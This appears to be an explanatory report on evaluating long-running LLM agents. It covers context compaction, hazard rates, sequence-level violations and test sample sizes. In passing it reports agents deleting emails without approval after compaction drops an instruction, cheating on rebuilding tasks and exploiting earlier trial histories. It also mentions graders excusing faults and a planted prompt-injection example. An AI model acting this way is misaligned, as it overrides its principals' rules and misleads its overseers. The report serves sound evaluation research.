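# Which evaluation methods detect failures that emerge over long LLM agent deployments

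## LLM agents, long deployments and the four standard tests

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and generates more text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, increasingly, do some clerical work.

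Some of these jobs can now run for days or weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on one such project, a web browser that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, built with a swarm of agents. Developers test agents before release, but mostly on much shorter tasks, so the tests can miss what happens later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" during limited internal use of a long-running model. Whether an evaluation method can detect such failures, preferably before they do damage, depends on how the agent works and how a long run affects it.

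### How an agent works

The model in an LLM agent receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates another sequence. The software around the model, called the harness, does everything else. It calls the model in a loop, supplies tools and manages the model's input. A tool is a function such as "search the catalogue" or "send an email". The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The harness also puts a system prompt, a fixed block of instructions about the model's role and rules, at the top of every input.

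*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness returns the contents. The model then requests an edit to line 42, then a test run. Each action and its result make up one step, so this job takes three steps before the model decides what to do about the test results. The agent's trajectory is the full ordered record of its steps, and a session is one continuous run from a fresh start to its end.

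Now take an invented case, an office purchasing agent that works for three weeks. The office and all the numbers are invented too. Staff send the agent requests; it searches supplier catalogues, places orders and emails colleagues about them. On the first morning the office manager sends it a message with three rules:

- no email to anyone outside the company
- approval from the manager for any single purchase above $100
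- no more than $500 a month in total

An hour later a colleague asks for printer paper. The agent takes four steps: it searches the catalogue, opens the page for a $38 box, orders it and emails the colleague a delivery date. The manager's rules are a few lines above the request in the model's input and the month's spending is $38, so only a fairly poor model would get this wrong.

Testing this agent means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and changing either can change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers built a harness that periodically reset its context. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, and the resets were "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

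### From the first hour to the third week

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 40 steps each working day and each step adds 5,000 tokens of catalogue pages, emails and order confirmations. Its history grows by 200,000 tokens a day and reaches 3 million after fifteen working days. A model's context window limits how much input it can take in a single call, and Claude Fable 5's is 1 million tokens, so the history stops fitting at the end of the first week. This agent accumulates history slowly because it spends most of the day waiting for people. For agents that work without pause, Osmani expects in *Long-running Agents* that no planned context window will hold even a 24-hour run.

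As the input grows, models get worse at recalling what is in it, even before the context window is full. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) and other works call this effect context rot. Many harnesses therefore shorten the history early.

The usual way to shorten an agent's history is context compaction, which replaces older parts with a summary. The harness interrupts the work, has the model write the summary, and resumes from it. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, includes the full instruction, which tells the model to "write a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task", with the progress so far, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data. Its harness then keeps only the original task, the summary and the latest step.

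Harnesses differ in what they keep when they summarize a conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries over the five most recently accessed files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a set-up that keeps the system prompt but replaces the whole conversation, including the user's first message, with a summary. The purchasing agent's three rules arrived in the user's first message, so under that harness they last only as long as each new summary restates them.

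Each summary also builds on the one before. A harness can store the complete record and could in principle summarize it afresh every time, but hardly any do, which Tirmazi and colleagues attribute to the expense and delay. They calculate that with Claude Fable 5, a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would need a new one for every query. Deployed agents work from the latest summary instead, so a detail missing from it is unlikely to reappear unless the agent finds it elsewhere.

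Salle and colleagues measured how many constraints were missing from agents' summaries. In one of their benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read, under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65, even though the summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked about half a rule on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73. Both models are now several releases old.

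How often compaction loses an instruction also depends on the kind of instruction. In 44 real coding sessions, compaction lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The manager's three rules are of the kinds that were lost more often. If the harness compacts at 200,000 tokens, roughly once a day, the purchasing agent reaches its tenth summary at the end of the second week.

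These results do not show that losing a rule in compaction leads an agent to break it. In the rebuilding runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot have started it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to delete any until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, prompted only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

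Restating the instruction right after compaction brought the count down to 13. That is a large drop, but losing the instruction can't explain the remaining 13. In one session shown in the paper, the summary had also recast the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open-weight model from 2025, so 30% is a poor estimate of how often a current frontier model would do this.

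A developer could protect the wording of the purchasing rules by moving them into the system prompt. This helps less with the $500 limit, because to apply it in week three the agent has to know how much it has already spent that month, and a fixed prompt doesn't contain that figure.

Agents keep facts of this kind in stored memory, which consists of files outside the context window that the agent reads and writes through tools. The system prompt for Anthropic's *Memory tool* instructs the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else, record its progress there, and assume that its context "might be reset at any moment". The files last from one session to the next. Without them, as Anthropic wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat, each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". If the purchasing agent logs every order in such a file, the running total survives any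 number of compactions, but so does any wrong entry. If the agent records a $90 order as $9, every later total will be $81 too low.

Agents also pass work to each other. A main agent may hand a search to a second agent that starts with an empty context. According to Anthropic, the second agent can use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. In an Anthropic harness for writing whole applications, one agent plans, another writes the code and a third examines the result, and they communicate through files. If the purchasing agent hands price comparisons to a helper, the helper knows the manager's rules only if the hand-off includes them. A helper that emails a supplier for a quote has broken the first rule, though its input may not have included that rule.

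On the Wednesday of the third week, someone asks the agent for a $60 keyboard. The agent should refuse, because the month's spending is already $455 and the limit is $500. The model is the same as when it ordered paper, but its input now consists of the system prompt, the twelfth summary, the day's latest steps and whatever it has read from its notes. Whether it answers correctly depends on whether that input includes both the limit and the amount spent.

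### The four standard tests

Developers have four common ways of testing an agent before they let it loose on an office:

- A unit test checks one component alone, with fixed inputs and known right answers. For the purchasing agent, it might call the order tool with an empty basket and check that the tool returns an error.
- An integration test checks that components work together, for example that an order requested by the model reaches the supplier's system with the right price. Testers can replace the model with prewritten replies, so that the test runs the same way every time.
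- In adversarial red-teaming, people or other models try to make the agent misbehave. They might plant a sentence on a supplier's web page that tells the agent to email the office's price list to an outside address.
- A policy compliance check compares the agent's behaviour with written rules. It looks for forbidden actions and for required steps that the agent left out, the two kinds of breach that Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, distinguish.

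Unit and integration tests come from ordinary software engineering. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, also applies software engineering's test pyramid to agents, with many quick unit tests at the bottom, then integration tests, then tests of the entire system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing each tool in isolation on normal use, errors and edge cases.

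The other two tests are not quite standard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests addressed security, performance, resilience, privacy or policy compliance, and most of those concerned security.

Every test also needs a grader, which decides whether the agent passed. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. According to Anthropic, programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Models can judge free text, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones. People give the best judgments but are slow and expensive.

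A program can grade much of the purchasing agent's conduct by comparing email addresses with the company's domain and adding up prices. It can't easily tell whether a manager who replies "fine by me if Dana agrees" has approved a request for a $140 chair. *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy compliance in a simulated flight-booking service, probably shows a typical split. Programs could check 16 of its 20 policies, and a model checked the other four during training, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed.

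Model graders are known to be lenient. Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate grading model did better, but only after several rounds of adjustment. In early runs it would find a real fault, dismiss it and approve the work.

A single pass is also weak evidence, because a model's output varies between runs. Huo and colleagues note that the same test can pass today and fail tomorrow with no change to the agent. Testers therefore run each task several times, and Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, with no files left over from the last one. In some of its internal evaluations, Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier trials. The advice is sound for comparing trials, but it means that a test of the purchasing agent's $500 limit begins with nothing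 spent, no summaries and the manager's message newly added to the input, unless the tester recreates the earlier weeks by hand.

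## What counts as a failure that emerges over a deployment

An emergent failure is one that appears over a deployment and that short tests from a fresh start do not predict. If the purchasing agent emails a supplier on its first morning, it has failed, but a short test would probably have caught that. If it follows the rule for ten days and emails a supplier on day eleven, something may have changed in its history, its memory or the office around it. Or nothing may have changed, and the agent may have had the same small chance of emailing a supplier since the first morning.

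### The risk at each step

Statisticians use the hazard to study how long things last. For an agent, it is the probability that the first failure happens at a given step, if none has happened before. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the hazard to agents in 20-step episodes, although the event there is an agent's decision to stop.

An agent finishes a task without a failure only if it gets through every step, so the probabilities of success at each step multiply. If the hazard is h at every step, the probability of success over H steps is (1 − h)^H. With a hazard of 1%, the probability of success over 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

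Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest job an agent can do at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − h) steps. For a success rate of 50%, a hazard of 1% allows 69 steps and a hazard of 0.1% allows 693. Getting 99.9% of steps right instead of 99% therefore makes the longest job about ten times longer, but a short test would barely detect the difference in accuracy.

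The formula assumes that one error ruins the whole job. Real agents fix many of their errors, so a tester has to decide which ones count. A purchasing agent that mistypes a search and tries again hasn't failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard, counting a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and takes the task off every path that could still solve it.

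The formula also assumes that the hazard stays constant. Suppose the purchasing agent's hazard is 0.1% for its first 100 steps, which take two and a half days, and 1% for the next 400. A 100-step test shows 90% success. Assuming a constant hazard, a developer would predict 0.999^500, or 61%, at step 500. The true figure is 0.999^100 × 0.99^400, or 1.6%. Repeating the 100-step test would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not detect the higher hazard after step 100.

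### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the agent reads four prices a day and misreads 1% of them, on day fifteen just as on day one. Over those fifteen days it reads 60 prices, and the chance of at least one misreading is 45%. This is accumulated error, in which failure becomes more likely over a longer deployment only because each step carries the same small risk. It is a borderline case of emergence, because enough short tests can predict it. A tester could have fresh agents read several thousand prices, measure the 1% error rate, and calculate the chance of a misreading over fifteen days. But a test suite with only ten prices would show no misreading about nine times out of ten.

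A failure is history-dependent if earlier events in the session or the contents of stored memory make it more likely. For example, an agent follows its manager's rule against outside email for days, then emails a supplier for a quote after compaction drops the rule. Testing fresh agents a thousand times would not reveal this failure, because a fresh agent still has the rule in its context. A wrong entry in the agent's notes can have a similar effect. So can goal drift, where the agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal, and authorization drift, where it stretches an old approval to cover new actions.

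A sequence-level violation is a series of steps that the rules allow individually but not together. For example, a colleague wants $240 worth of headsets, and the agent places three $80 orders without asking the manager. Each order is under the $100 limit for a single purchase, but the manager would presumably consider them one $240 purchase. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks with the same structure, in which authorized actions combine to cause harm. The $60 keyboard that takes the month's spending past $500 is also a sequence-level violation, since the purchase would be acceptable on its own.

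An agent could split an order in its first hour, with its history intact, and a short test might catch it. But if the three orders go out on a Monday, the Thursday and the following Tuesday, a one-day test would include only one $80 order, which would look normal.

The last kind, multi-agent failure, arises from the interaction of several agents. Suppose the floor above has its own purchasing agent. Both agents read a message that the shared printer is out of toner, and each orders a $90 cartridge. Each trajectory looks fine alone, with a request, a search, an order and a confirmation. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), a broad taxonomy with little data of its own, describes agents that keep working from different versions of information they should share. People notice only the secondary symptoms, such as repeated attempts.

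### When a failure began

A failure can show up long after the error that caused it. For example, an agent might record a $90 order as $9 on day three and overspend on day twelve as a result. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a paper on locating errors in long trajectories, looks for the earliest step where a correct action, followed by correct steps to the end, would have turned the failure into a success. By that rule, the agent's failure began on day three.

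*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) reports a similar case from a production system. The first step of a pipeline matched a client to a near-duplicate of the correct record. The second step fetched that record's profile and the third applied risk rules to it. Every step passed its own validation checks, and the error took several days to find.

The date we assign to a failure affects the hazard. The purchasing agent seems to become riskier in its third week if we date its failure to the overspending, but not if we date it to the wrong entry, an ordinary early slip that led to the rest.

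### Rare failures and changes outside

Some failures appear only after release but are not caused by long runs. Suppose the agent fails on 1 in 10,000 first mornings, when a supplier's page has an odd layout. A developer who tests 200 first mornings has a 2% chance of seeing the failure. If 10,000 offices then adopt the agent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees it on day one. The arithmetic is the same as for accumulated error, but here the risk grows with the number of separate short jobs rather than the length of any one job, so more short tests would find the problem.

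Failures can also emerge because the agent's environment changes. A supplier might switch from prices per box to prices per pack on day nine. An agent started that morning would then make the same mistake as one that had run since the beginning. Pandey describes a service that began timing out and returned old cached values. The agent relied on these values in later decisions, and wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the system logs recorded no failures. The provider may also update the model, which Vinay calls version drift.

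One way to tell these cases apart is to give a fresh agent the same request on the same day. If the fresh agent fails just as often over repeated runs, the long-running agent's history probably didn't cause the failure. If the long-running agent fails more often because its notes still contain last week's prices, the failure is history-dependent, even though the supplier's price change triggered it.

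### Ord's half-life and the replies

If hazards were constant in practice, developers could measure success on short tasks and calculate it for longer ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that hazards were roughly constant, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The data covered 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. In this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

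Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord claimed only that a constant hazard fitted about as well as METR's more complex curve and was the simplest assumption. A constant hazard predicts that the task length an agent can manage with 80% success should be about a third of the length it manages with 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths across models, a wider gap than a constant hazard predicts.

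In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because of a new fit of a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. For AI agents, k was about 0.6, and it was significantly below 1 for every model. For humans, it was about 0.37.

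The data do not establish that an agent becomes safer once it has survived the first part of a long task, though that would be good news for three-week deployments. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length, however well measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Because tasks differ in difficulty, the average hazard among surviving tasks can fall even if each task's hazard stays constant. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and half have 0.1%. The average hazard starts at 0.55%. By step 300, 95% of the hard tasks have failed but only 26% of the easy ones, so the tasks still going are nearly all easy. Their average hazard is 0.16%, less than a third of the starting value. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

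Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks differ in difficulty, because the more they differ, the more two runs of one task will tend to succeed together or fail together. Zhao used this agreement to correct METR's data for differences in difficulty and found no evidence of a falling hazard. The hazard seemed to rise for many frontier models, but that result depended on which tasks were included. In METR's newer data, it held for nine of ten frontier models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

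The correction also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B was given chains of 24 steps and chains of 48 steps that began with the same 24. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain (87%) but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one (72%). With gpt-oss-20b, at 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31 percentage points.

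Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. This complicates testing because the first day of a three-week job may be harder than a one-day test, even before any history has built up.

Zhao also compared the first and second halves of the same long runs, which requires no assumption about short tasks. In all four experiments, the risk of a first error built up faster in the second half on at least some of the chains. This is the most direct evidence here of a rising hazard, though it comes from two small models doing arithmetic without tools.

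Performance falls more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a human anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. The average share of the work done correctly fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. The longer tasks were different tasks, so the comparison has the same weakness as METR's, but it's still a good reason not to apply a decay rate measured on coding to an agent that buys paper.

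### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues examined one way history could raise the risk. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

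To find out why, they rewrote the models' histories to contain either only correct answers or a chosen share of wrong ones. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, scoring only whether the model updated the previous sum correctly, even if that sum was already wrong. The models did worse the more errors a history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they too got worse after a history with errors.

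Self-conditioning starts only after an error. The hazard concerns only the first failure, so if any error counts as a failure, self-conditioning cannot raise it. Self-conditioning matters for agents that can keep working after small errors, such as a purchasing agent that corrects one misread price and then becomes more likely to misread another. The runs with error-free histories are more direct evidence about the hazard, and in those runs the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard did rise.

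It is doubtful how far self-conditioning applies to current agents. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. *LEAF* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that a record of failed attempts can help. With three attempts at a task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 86% of the time when it kept the history of its earlier attempts and 62% when each retry began with a fresh agent. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%.

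Field data on this question is hard to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, an older coding agent, running on GPT-4. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have confused the agent, or the files where edits fail may be harder to edit.

The purchasing agent also differs from these models because its mistakes have effects outside the transcript. In Sinha and colleagues' main experiment, a wrong answer existed only in the history, whereas a wrong order is also recorded in the supplier's system, and deleting it from the agent's history doesn't stop the delivery. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates errors in the history from errors in the world, and finds that removing an error from the history hurts when the error remains in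 the world.

### Mittal's 10,664 trajectories

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) is the largest direct test of the constant hazard in agents. It covers nine models and 10,664 trajectories. In three of its four tasks, the model receives a stream of operations, such as transfers between accounts, and then has to give the result. In the fourth, the agent has to follow a hidden chain, calling a tool at each link to find the next.

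Mittal compared how well three curves fit the decline in success with length: the constant-hazard formula, a sudden cliff and a straight line. The constant-hazard formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal did not test a gradually rising hazard, so this result can't rule one out.

On the hidden chain, success fell much faster than a constant hazard allows. These are the success rates for four of the models:

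| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

If the hazard were constant, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success rate at eight links would imply 76% at sixteen, but its actual rate was 13%. The percentages all match multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Even with so few runs, a drop from 13 successes to two is too large to be noise. Either the hazard rose during the run or the longer chain was harder from its first link, as in Zhao's arithmetic, and success rates at the end of a task can't distinguish between these explanations.

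Mittal argues that the hazard rises, citing different evidence. In long trajectories, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But the share can also fall when the hazard is constant. If an agent gets one account balance wrong, later balances that depend on it can be wrong even if every later calculation is right. With a constant hazard of 3% per step over 30 steps, and no recovery from errors, the share of correct steps is 85% in the first ten steps and 46% in the last ten.

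Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered and that errors "propagate silently", which fits this reading. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) shows the same pattern in a simple counting task. Once a model's counter was wrong, it stayed wrong, but stating the correct value fixed it. To show a rising hazard, Mittal would have to count only first errors, among trajectories that were correct up to that point. The raw trajectories are public, so someone could still do this.

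The study also tries to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of input length. In one condition, the model received one operation per turn and kept its full history. In another, the operations and turns were the same, but the model kept only recent history and a carried-over state. In a third, it received all the operations in a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one. The model did worse overall with the single prompt, but its performance declined at about the same rate as with the full history.

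Mittal concludes that agents degrade because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The steeper decline with a shortened history is weak evidence for this, because shortening the history also removed information the agent may have needed. It is better evidence that shortening an agent's history worsens its performance, which matters for any agent that relies on compaction.

All of these results come from synthetic tasks and from models that are small or old by late 2026. In another of Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 without written-out reasoning couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn, while GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176. The collapse that Mittal reports at sixteen links is therefore weak evidence of how far a current agent can get.

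None of these studies measures how a frontier agent's risk of failure at each step changes over weeks of work. That risk may not change smoothly. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, the unapproved deletions began only after compaction, so any curve fitted to the earlier steps would have put the risk close to zero.

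## What a test needs in order to detect a failure

Suppose a summary drops the manager's rule about outside email on day eleven, and the purchasing agent writes to a supplier that afternoon. A test has to meet four conditions to detect this failure:

- reach: the test gets the agent into the situation in which it fails
- record: the tester keeps evidence of what the agent did
- criterion: a grader can tell from that evidence that the agent failed
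- sample: the tester does enough runs for the failure to occur in at least one

A test must meet all four conditions to detect a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why reach is necessary. Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2023, had a persona that drifted over long conversations, and in one it told a user that his marriage was unhappy and urged him to end it. Anyone who read the transcript could see the problem, and users and journalists ran into it soon after launch. But a test made up of short conversations would have missed it, however many the tester ran. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

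A test must record the evidence of a failure, which the final state may not contain. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the final booking is right, and a tester who saves only the final state of the booking database has no trace of the missing check. In the cached-values case that Pandey reported, the problem showed only when someone compared slow tool responses with shifts in later decisions, so a record of the decisions alone would not have been enough. Compaction can also remove evidence from an agent's context. By the end of week three, the purchasing agent's context may contain no sign of the email from day eleven, so the harness needs to save the full trajectory elsewhere.

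A test can miss a failure because it lacks the right criterion, as with the three $80 headset orders. All three are in the log, but a program that compares each order with the $100 limit passes them all, however many times the test is run. Criteria can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used simulation of customer service. When they dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly, which suggests that the errors had mostly caused good work to be scored as failure.

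The clearest evidence on sample size comes from single questions, not long sessions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and used a judge model to grade the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of requests got a harmful answer. When 10,000 answers per request were sampled at random, 74% of requests got at least one. Some of these could be the judge's mistakes, since wrongly flagging 1 answer in 10,000 would be enough to flag 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's error rate is probably well below 1 in 10,000.

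### The argument against short tests

The argument that short tests cannot detect emergent failures has three premises:

1. The failure depends on a state that builds up over the deployment.
2. A short test starts fresh and stops before the agent gets into that state.
3. The agent's behaviour from a fresh start does not predict its behaviour in that state.

If all three hold, the test misses the failure no matter how often the tester repeats it. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, the unapproved deletions began only after compaction, so a tester who stopped every session just before compaction would have recorded 100 passes.

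However, each premise has exceptions. Accumulated error doesn't depend on a built-up state, so short tests can predict it, but only if they precisely measure the chance of failure per step (the hazard). A hazard of 0.1% gives a 45% chance of failure over the purchasing agent's 600 steps, and a hazard of 0.2% gives 70%. A tester who sees one failure in 1,000 steps can't tell these two hazards apart. The calculation also underestimates the risk if the hazard rises during the deployment.

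A short test can also start from a prepared state. A tester could write a summary that lacks the email rule, start the agent from it, and perhaps see the failure within a few steps. This only helps if the tester already suspects the summary, and the agent may behave differently in a prepared state than in one it reached by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "transport assumption" for the belief that results carry over from one to the other, and points out that tests from prepared states do not check it.

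Some weaknesses also show early. In the rebuilding runs by Salle and colleagues, the first summary already omitted an average of nearly one of the three rules. A test that ran just past the first compaction would have revealed the weakness, though not how bad it would be by the thirtieth compaction. An agent that treats "fine by me if Dana agrees" as approval for a chair will probably make that mistake in its first hour.

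Short tests from a fresh start miss failures that give no early sign and depend on an agent history that no tester has thought to construct.

### How much a clean record shows

If the agent fails in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A tester who runs 300 sessions has a 26% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 session in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 sessions.

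The p in this formula is the fraction of sessions in which the test detects a failure, so it also depends on the other three conditions. Suppose a third of the test sessions reach the dangerous state, the agent fails in 3% of those, the harness records everything, and the grader recognises half the failures. Then p is 1/3 × 3% × 1/2, or 0.5%. If the test never reaches the state, p is zero, and running more sessions won't detect the failure.

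If every session is clean, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n sessions in a row would all be clean only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n. After 300 clean sessions, the bound is about 1%, so there could still be about 1,000 failures in 100,000 sessions. For the purchasing agent, whose sessions last three weeks, 300 sessions add up to about 17 years of simulated office work.

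Most agent tests use far fewer runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which was enough to measure how much results vary. But five runs of a task without a failure give an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate (the 3/n rule is too rough for such small numbers). Running 26 airline tasks five times each produces 130 runs but covers only 26 situations.

Some methods can measure rare failures with fewer runs, at least for single questions. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. This method would be much harder to use on a three-week session, because each weight would have to be calculated from everything the agent wrote. Over hundreds of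 steps, a few runs would probably account for most of the estimate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a beta test can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for changes over time. An agent's inputs do change in this way between its first day and its third week.

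### Why 1,000 steps are not 1,000 samples

Steps in one session share a history, so they tend to be all safe or all unsafe. Many steps from one session therefore provide less evidence than the same number of separate sessions, though they may be cheaper to run.

Suppose that in one session in ten, a summary omits the email rule at step 200 and the agent then breaks the rule in 5% of its remaining steps, while in the other nine sessions it never breaks the rule. Over many 1,000-step sessions, 0.4% of all steps are violations. A single session has only about a 10% chance of containing a violation, because violations occur only in sessions whose summary omitted the rule. If steps were independent, the same violation rate would make that chance 98%. Running the session for another 1,000 steps would barely raise the 10% chance, whereas running ten separate sessions would raise it to 65%.

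Testing the stages of a failure separately and multiplying the results can also underestimate the probability of the whole failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example with two stages, both of which happen only if some hidden factor is present for the whole attempt. If the factor is present in 10% of attempts, testing each stage from a fresh start gives 10% for each. Multiplying gives 1%, but the true probability of both stages happening is 10%.

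How much risk a test with no observed failures can rule out also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress towards the failure between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test of a dangerous capability, where the agent completing the task would be the dangerous outcome. The agent had failed all ten runs at each of the task's four stages. They asked how many single-stage attempts an agent could make in deployment before those 40 failed runs no longer supported a risk below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer was at least 169 if every failed attempt sent the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent kept the stages it had completed.

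Stored memory can make the second case more realistic for long deployments. If a serious breach by the purchasing agent takes four separate slips, and its notes preserve each one, the slips can accumulate over three weeks without happening in a row.

### The 1993 results

Aircraft software engineers met these limits long before LLM agents existed. Some aircraft systems had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of operation. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, about 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000.

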